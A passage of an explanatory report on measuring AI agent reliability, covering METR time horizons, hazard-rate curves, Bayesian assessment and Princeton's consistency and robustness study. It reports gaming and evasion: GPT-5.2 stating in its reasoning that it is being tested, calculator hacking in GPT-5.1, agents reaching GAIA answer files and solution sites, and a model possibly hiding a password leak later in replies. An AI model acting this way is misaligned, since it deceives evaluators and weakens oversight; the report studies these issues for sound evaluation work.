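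GPT-5.2 also wrote in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was being tested. It did so in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found no such statements in tests of ordinary ability, including coding benchmarks. So test awareness probably matters more for claims that an agent won't do something forbidden than for claims that it can fix a bug. Tests built from past conversations came much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on all three of the study's measures of test awareness.

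### Starting from prior evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian inference combines this earlier evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few people can justify that much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that requires less, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

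For example, an assessor may be 75% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 runs, and want to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. In the worst case, the favourable 75% sits exactly at one in 100,000. The other 25% sits just above one in 10,000, where the system misses the requirement by so little that tests are least likely to expose it. With θ for the initial confidence, ε for the better failure rate and b for the required one, the confidence after n clean runs is at least

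θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Under this formula, confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 failure-free runs, compared with 30,000 for the zero-failure bound. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs about 32,700, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. Like the zero-failure bound, the formula assumes that runs are independent.

Leaving the prior partly unspecified can greatly increase the number of failure-free runs needed to support a claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this approach with a common default, the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free runs are enough to show a 99% probability that the next 46 runs will all succeed. If the assessor specifies only how much of that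 prior's probability falls into each of three broad ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires 46,861. After one failure, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Most of the shorter record's apparent strength therefore came from the exact shape of the prior, for which there may be no evidence.

The obvious source of prior evidence about an agent is the record of the model it replaces, and that record is often a good guide. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so nobody could have found it in the previous model's record. Salako and Muhammad concede that claims of very high reliability need prior beliefs strong enough to dominate the result. An assessor might have grounds to believe, for example, that a simple shutdown system's program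 contains no faults, but it is hard to see what would justify such a strong belief about a language model.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The zero-failure bound treats all runs without a failure the same, however close the agent came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes that closeness into account. For each test query, it estimates the probability that the model responds with an unwanted behaviour, even if the model never does so in the test. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

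Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10%. The actual method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). The researchers plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

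They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In 86% of cases, forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability in a deployment of 90,000 queries, which is useful accuracy for a quantity that can span many orders of magnitude. The researchers also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, but they did not test agents at work. Applying the method to agents would take a lot of computing, because estimating the probability of a rare action usually requires repeating each task many times. Repeating 1,000 tasks a hundred times each takes 100,000 runs.

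The method also requires test queries from the same distribution as real ones, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that even this may not be enough. The scores must continue along the line far beyond the tested range, and the test set must happen to include the riskiest kinds of query. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

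Some newer methods make rare failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from that version as from the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps, since plain sampling can't feasibly measure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Schwarzer and Niekum object that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous, which is a serious concern when the agent has access to real systems.

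They propose retraining the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. A model trained to reduce this error might do so without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before training, 388 of the replies contained the password, and afterwards none did. If those replies count as independent, the zero-failure bound on the leak rate is still about 0.04% for prompts of the same kind.

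## How success falls as tasks get longer

Agents fail long tasks often enough that researchers can count the failures directly. The best-known counts come from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A company that wants 99% of its routine jobs to go right needs the time horizon at 99%, which nobody has measured well. Estimates of it depend on how success falls as tasks get longer.

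### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to do tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks without such timings.

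Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic grader marked every run as a success or a failure. To these results the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

S(t), the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The 50% horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

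The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

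### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones and grew at about the same pace.

METR then began to run out of hard tasks. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the suite still had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because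 the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for them were more often guesses. By May 2026, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

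In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. Progress was less impressive on tasks that call for judgment. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

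It is unclear how long this growth will last. Before the November update, Moss showed in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable growth models fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. If one task in fifty is impossible because of a setup mistake, even a perfect agent scores 98%. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 independent runs without a failure, on tasks of about the same length.

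METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown together. This is weaker support than it may seem, since the two aren't fully independent estimates. As METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the limits of time horizons, both come from one curve with two parameters. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the same curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks.

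### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's correction

Another way to get a 99% horizon is to assume something about how risk builds up over a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. If h is again the 50% horizon, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon, h, works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Success falls to 50% on tasks of length h, 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h. The 80% horizon is the t at which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The 99% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.99), or about h/69. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail at a rate of about 2.6% per human-hour, whether it was in the first hour of a task or the twentieth.

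We would expect a constant hazard if a task were a series of equally risky steps and any mistake made the whole task fail. But agents can often recover from mistakes, and they have become better at it. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by the later o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon.

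Ord's formula fitted the early data well, but it makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% one, and METR had measured a gap of four to six times. In 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The parameter s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as t grows. With κ = 0.7, each doubling of t lowers the hazard by about 19%, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, a ratio in the middle of METR's range. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction and wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life"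 and that their hazard falls as a task goes on.

### What the choice of curve implies

The choice of curve makes a large difference at both ends of the range. If h is the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve gives a success rate of 2^(−(t/h)^κ) on a task of length t. Its 99% horizon is therefore h × (1/69)^(1/κ), or about h/420 when κ = 0.7. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. For METR's logistic curve, it assumes that the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

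| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 108-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 5.3 hours | 4 minutes | 16% |
| Logistic | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 23% |

These figures are extrapolations. The Weibull and logistic curves give nearly the same 80% horizon, so data at that level could hardly distinguish them, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. Hamilton's range for κ, from 0.6 to 0.9, gives 99% horizons between about 1.4 and 15 minutes. A falling hazard also has an upside, since it means agents succeed at more of the longest tasks than Ord's formula predicts.

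The 99% column is also doubtful because all three curves rise to 100% as task length approaches zero, which METR's human data don't support. People failed 13 of 249 attempts (about 5%) at tasks lasting between one and 30 seconds, presumably through slips and misreadings that have little to do with length. If agents also fail at least 1% of the time for such reasons, however short the task, they have no 99% horizon.

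The other reason is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty at these lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, so it increases much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. All three 99% horizons in the table fall within that two-to-30-minute range. If difficulty is also nearly flat there for an agent this capable, the agent would do about as well on 23-minute tasks as on four-minute ones, and a tiny error in its measured success rate would move its 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

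### Easy and hard tasks behind one curve

A more basic problem with the Weibull fits is that they describe how success differs between short and long tasks, while Ord's revised conclusion is about what happens during a single task. The difference matters when deciding whether to split up a job. Splitting a ten-hour job into ten one-hour jobs should help if risk builds up as the agent works, but if the start of a task is the riskiest part, the agent has to go through that part ten times.

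Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are routine and an agent never fails them. On the other half it has a constant hazard, with a half-life of five hours. Its overall success rate is 75% on five-hour tasks, 62.5% on ten-hour tasks and about 56% on fifteen-hour tasks. The success rate falls by a quarter over the first five hours of task length, by a sixth over the next five and by a tenth over the five after that. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard doesn't fall during any task, because routine tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

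Zhao proves that this holds more generally. Whenever β is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards would produce METR's logistic curve exactly. This condition is equivalent to the 80% horizon being at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which fits the gap METR reported in 2025. If β is below 1, either falling hazards within tasks or rising ones could also produce the curve. More data of the same kind couldn't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve. In Zhao's model, a fitted κ of 0.7 shows only that the true shape within tasks is at least 0.7.

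Averaging over easy and hard tasks also makes the success curve flatter than it would be for a task of typical difficulty for its length. According to Moss, the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two curves.

### What repeated runs can add

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard changes during a task, which the curve cannot. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same difficulty. In the invented example, two runs both succeed on 62.5% of five-hour tasks (always on the routine half and a quarter of the time on the rest), which equals the single-run success rate on ten-hour tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the single task with the same chance of success would be more than twice as long, and if it rose, less than twice as long.

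An agent's repeated runs of the same METR task usually have the same outcome. Zhao cites a finding by Fithian and a colleague that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, the horizon at which four runs all succeed was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. A constant risk of failure throughout a task would make it four times shorter, so the smaller drop suggests that the risk rises as the task goes on.

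Zhao's reanalysis of two METR datasets supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. None of more than 600 combinations of model and analysis method gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. Among the strongest models, the main analysis favoured a rising hazard for all five in the older dataset and nine of ten in the newer one. When it included only tasks that people had been timed on, those counts fell to three of five and none of ten. Apparent changes in hazard may therefore come partly from how METR estimated the lengths of the other tasks.

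### Steps that get harder inside a longer task

Even good data on repeated runs would not settle what happens within a task, because METR's one-hour and ten-hour tasks are different tasks. Inferring the hazard within a task requires assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as the same work would be on its own. Zhao shows that one can seldom check this assumption using only results recorded at the end of each task. If early steps are harder in longer tasks, the end results look just like those of tasks in which the risk builds up gradually.

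Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments with preregistered main comparisons. Each puzzle was a chain of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number from the other. The 24-step version of each puzzle was exactly the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the task being longer. Each experiment used 100 new puzzles, each run eight times at every length.

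In the pilot, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In further experiments, the drop was 9.5 to 14 percentage points. With the model's recommended settings, most of the drop came just before the long task's halfway point. Between steps 19 and 24, 1.8% of the runs that were still correct went wrong in the short task, compared with 13.4% in the long one.

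Most of this effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. Lengthening them added only 144 tokens but lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, even when the question asked only for the first 24 results. Asking for more results made little difference. In a longer version of the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 31.5 points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. About half of that drop came from the longer lists. Asking for more steps seemed to matter too, but that comparison also removed a sentence from the prompt.

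When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a puzzle as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value, the model's error rate fell to about that of the short task. Splitting long work may help in the same way, but only if a person or program can check the intermediate result. Otherwise, any mistake in the first part carries over into the second.

These were arithmetic puzzles for two fairly small models without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for a coding agent. The same mechanism could plausibly affect coding agents, since a larger project often starts with longer instructions and more files. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers could test this with little effort by making tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point along the way.

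### Whose hours count

Every horizon also depends on whom METR timed, because some people take much longer than others to do the same work. Kwa and colleagues compared times on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held for long tasks, work at a 27-hour horizon in contractor time would take someone who knows the project well between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

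METR accepts this point. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and says its times probably overstate how long an expert with more background would need.

Leaving out failed attempts could bias the times in the other direction. Outside the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR's averages exclude the other attempts, many of which might have taken longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

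The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and doesn't change their growth rate. An error that differed between short and long tasks could change the growth rate, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

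### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the benchmark as unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had already examined this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but had improved at a similar rate on both. All of these tasks came from METR's own suite, so even the messier half may be much tidier than ordinary office work.

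METR also replies that benchmarks in other fields show similar exponential growth, though at very different levels. In a response carried by Transformer, the critic objects that those benchmarks share many of the same flaws: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take people, the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies train their models heavily on this sort of problem. If so, the agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same mistakes could affect them all.

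The two sides disagree less about how long the horizons are than about how fast they are growing. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons projected from METR's trend are many times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work.

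## Tests that repeat, reword and disturb the same task

METR gives an agent working tools and the same instruction on every attempt. In ordinary use, customers phrase the same request differently, databases time out, and suppliers change their date formats without notice. In the Princeton study whose unusual definition of reliability came up earlier, Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents cope with such variation. The final version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the scores.

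### How the study disturbs a task

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that people typically answer correctly more than 90% of the time. An agent has to browse the web, read files or do calculations to reach a short answer, which the grader compares with a stored one. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 were faulty.

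Under the published protocol, each agent attempts every unchanged task five times. The researchers then disturb the task in three ways. They have GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They make tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts and server errors. They also change data formats, so that a departure at "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

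After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent.

### Consistency and robustness

With five runs per task, the outcome consistency formula from earlier, (2p − 1)², gives 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four, and 0.04 for three. A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its true score would be 0, but five runs per task would give 0.2 on average.

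Two further scores compare the steps the agent took in different runs. The first compares how often each kind of action occurred, and the second compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and cancels the flight, and on the next run checks the policy first. The mix of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one three-action list into the other takes two edits, so the second score is 0.33. A separate score for resource use falls as cost and running time vary more between runs. The consistency dimension gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

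To measure robustness, the researchers divide the agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 72% when they are reworded scores 0.9 for rewording. The overall robustness score is the average over the three disturbances.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability depends on how useful the agent's stated confidence is. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. The researchers sort the N answers into bins of similar confidence and compute

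calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5. An agent that solves seven tasks in ten and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check.

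The overall predictability score combines both qualities. It is a form of the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% would score 0.79.

### Safety and the overall score

The safety score described earlier counts only the worst violation in each run. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with a mean severity of 0.6, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Overall reliability is the average of the other three dimensions.

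### What the agents scored

In November 2026 the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 for reliability. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate agent and the third most reliable, at 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives that model a reliability score of 0.89 on the airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA.

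Agents handled tool faults better than reworded tasks. Eight of the 15 agents scored a full 1.00 for tool faults, while scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Calibration ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 and was much better in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the lowest average discrimination, at 0.54, so its confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks it had got right.

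Recent models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The table compares an early model with two recent ones on the 26 airline tasks, using figures from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
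|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with a violation | 64% | 5% | 6% |

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

How far reliability has lagged behind accuracy depends heavily on how one reads the scores. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the airline tasks fell by about half, from 39.7% to 20.5%, and the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about 40%, from 0.19 to 0.11. Measured this way, accuracy improved only slightly more than reliability. The lag is clearer on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

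Outcome consistency also understates a large improvement, because it counts consistent failure as much as consistent success. Every accuracy figure in the table is a multiple of 1/78, which fits three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five runs in the protocol. With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 therefore means that its runs agreed on 21 tasks and split on five. It succeeded in 62 of the 78 runs, so it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. The same arithmetic gives 12 or 13 tasks for GPT-5.2 and at most three for Claude 3 Haiku. The number of tasks solved in every run rose at least sixfold in two years, while outcome consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

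Smaller models often scored as well as larger ones for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Scoring may be another reason, because smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt, which raises their consistency score.

Of the other two dimensions, robustness was already near its ceiling in the early models, so it had little room to rise, and including it in the average makes overall progress look slow. Predictability partly measures accuracy, so it can rise even if an agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. An agent that always reports its average success rate, a, as its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will pass from those it will fail, but its score of 1 − a(1 − a) still rises from 0.75 to 0.91 as accuracy goes from 50% to 90%. At GPT-5.5's accuracy on the airline tasks, the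 formula gives 0.837, close to its actual predictability score of 0.844.

An outside review posted on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, recommended checking whether the twelve metrics are correlated with one another. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, overall reliability has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of it. Predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference in reliability between the first agent and the last.

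They also consider the objection that a separate measure is redundant because sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below that, one agent may always fail the same fifth of its tasks while another fails a different fifth each time, and only the first can be safely kept away from the tasks it can't do. This is a good reason to run tasks repeatedly. But such differences quickly become smaller as accuracy approaches 100%. Outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² for an agent with average accuracy a, so at 99% accuracy it is at least 0.96. In high-stakes work, a random failure in every hundred tasks could still be unacceptable, yet it would barely lower the consistency score.

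Rabanser and colleagues say that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. In February 2026 they rejected a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. Their expectation is a reasonable guess, but the study has no data near those accuracy levels.

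### How much depends on the design

There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points. If the tasks are a random sample of airline requests, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight points. Princeton University's *Provider: Google* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5 by 82.1% to 79.5%, a difference of two runs out of 78. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ in outcome consistency by one task, and their rule-breaking rates of 5% and 6% correspond to four and five runs. These figures can show that Claude 3 Haiku was much worse than the recent models, but not which recent model is safest.

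The fault test was also gentler than its fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls. In a run of 20 calls, it would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any errors. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents handle outages well.

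The rewordings don't always preserve the difficulty of a task. In one sample question, the user asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a reworded version, the user asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other rewordings may have lost information. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning, but the study doesn't describe any check that it did.

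Differences in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may have put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but warn that this may overstate consistency, since an agent may need a higher temperature to do its best work. They kept the companies' default settings for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so the comparison over time may reflect changes in the settings as well as in the models.

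Each benchmark also used a single harness, and the choice of harness can change the results a lot. The same Princeton group reports in *HAL* that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing the results of scientific papers, once the group switched to a harness built on Claude Code. The group also corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex in future work.

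The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the way the study converts its ratings to weights makes violations look milder. GPT-4o rates each violation from 0 to 10, under instructions that define 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposing personal data as an example. The study then counts scores up to 8 as medium and gives them half weight. This partly explains its finding that most violations were of low to moderate severity.

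Weighting the three dimensions equally is also a choice, as are the weights within each dimension. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users may want to leave out the scores for actions, because taking different routes to a good result can be useful. If consistency counted only outcomes, Gemini 3.5 Flash would move from third place to roughly level with the leader.

Mistakes in the metrics can be hard to spot. The first version used a wrong variance formula that gave a task a consistency score of zero unless all its runs agreed. The overall score, which ranged from 30% to 75%, was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers reported the mistake. With the corrected formula and newer models included, the dashboard's averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. The old score is easier to interpret, though. In March 2026, all five runs agreed on about 52% of the airline tasks,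 averaged over 13 agents.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

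Removing these tasks raised accuracy and predictability but barely changed consistency and robustness. In March 2026, the best accuracy among 13 agents was 58.8% on Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on the 26 sound tasks. Average accuracy rose from 44% to 62%, and average predictability from 0.53 to 0.67.

Errors in the answer key lower predictability scores because an agent that is confident and right gets marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. If all 24 faulty tasks had unreachable answers, a perfect agent that was always certain would score 52% on accuracy and 0.52 on calibration. The researchers made the same point to the US standards agency NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and called their findings preliminary. Errors in the benchmark therefore caused much of the apparent overconfidence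 of earlier agents. τ-bench's retail tasks had problems too, and Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, says the 2026 successor, τ³-bench, contains more than 75 task fixes.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. A folder the agents could read contained a file with the correct answer. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host copies of the questions and solutions. The Princeton group closed all three routes for the final version. It also repaired faults that had held agents back, including a missing software component that made them fail every task with a spreadsheet.

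### Run-to-run variation in other studies

Coding agents vary between runs as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with three models and two harnesses. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The difference between two single-run scores would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a published improvement of two or three points may be pure chance. A score from a single run of 26 tasks will usually be noisier than one from 500. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the model's output, and small early differences grew into different approaches to the bug.

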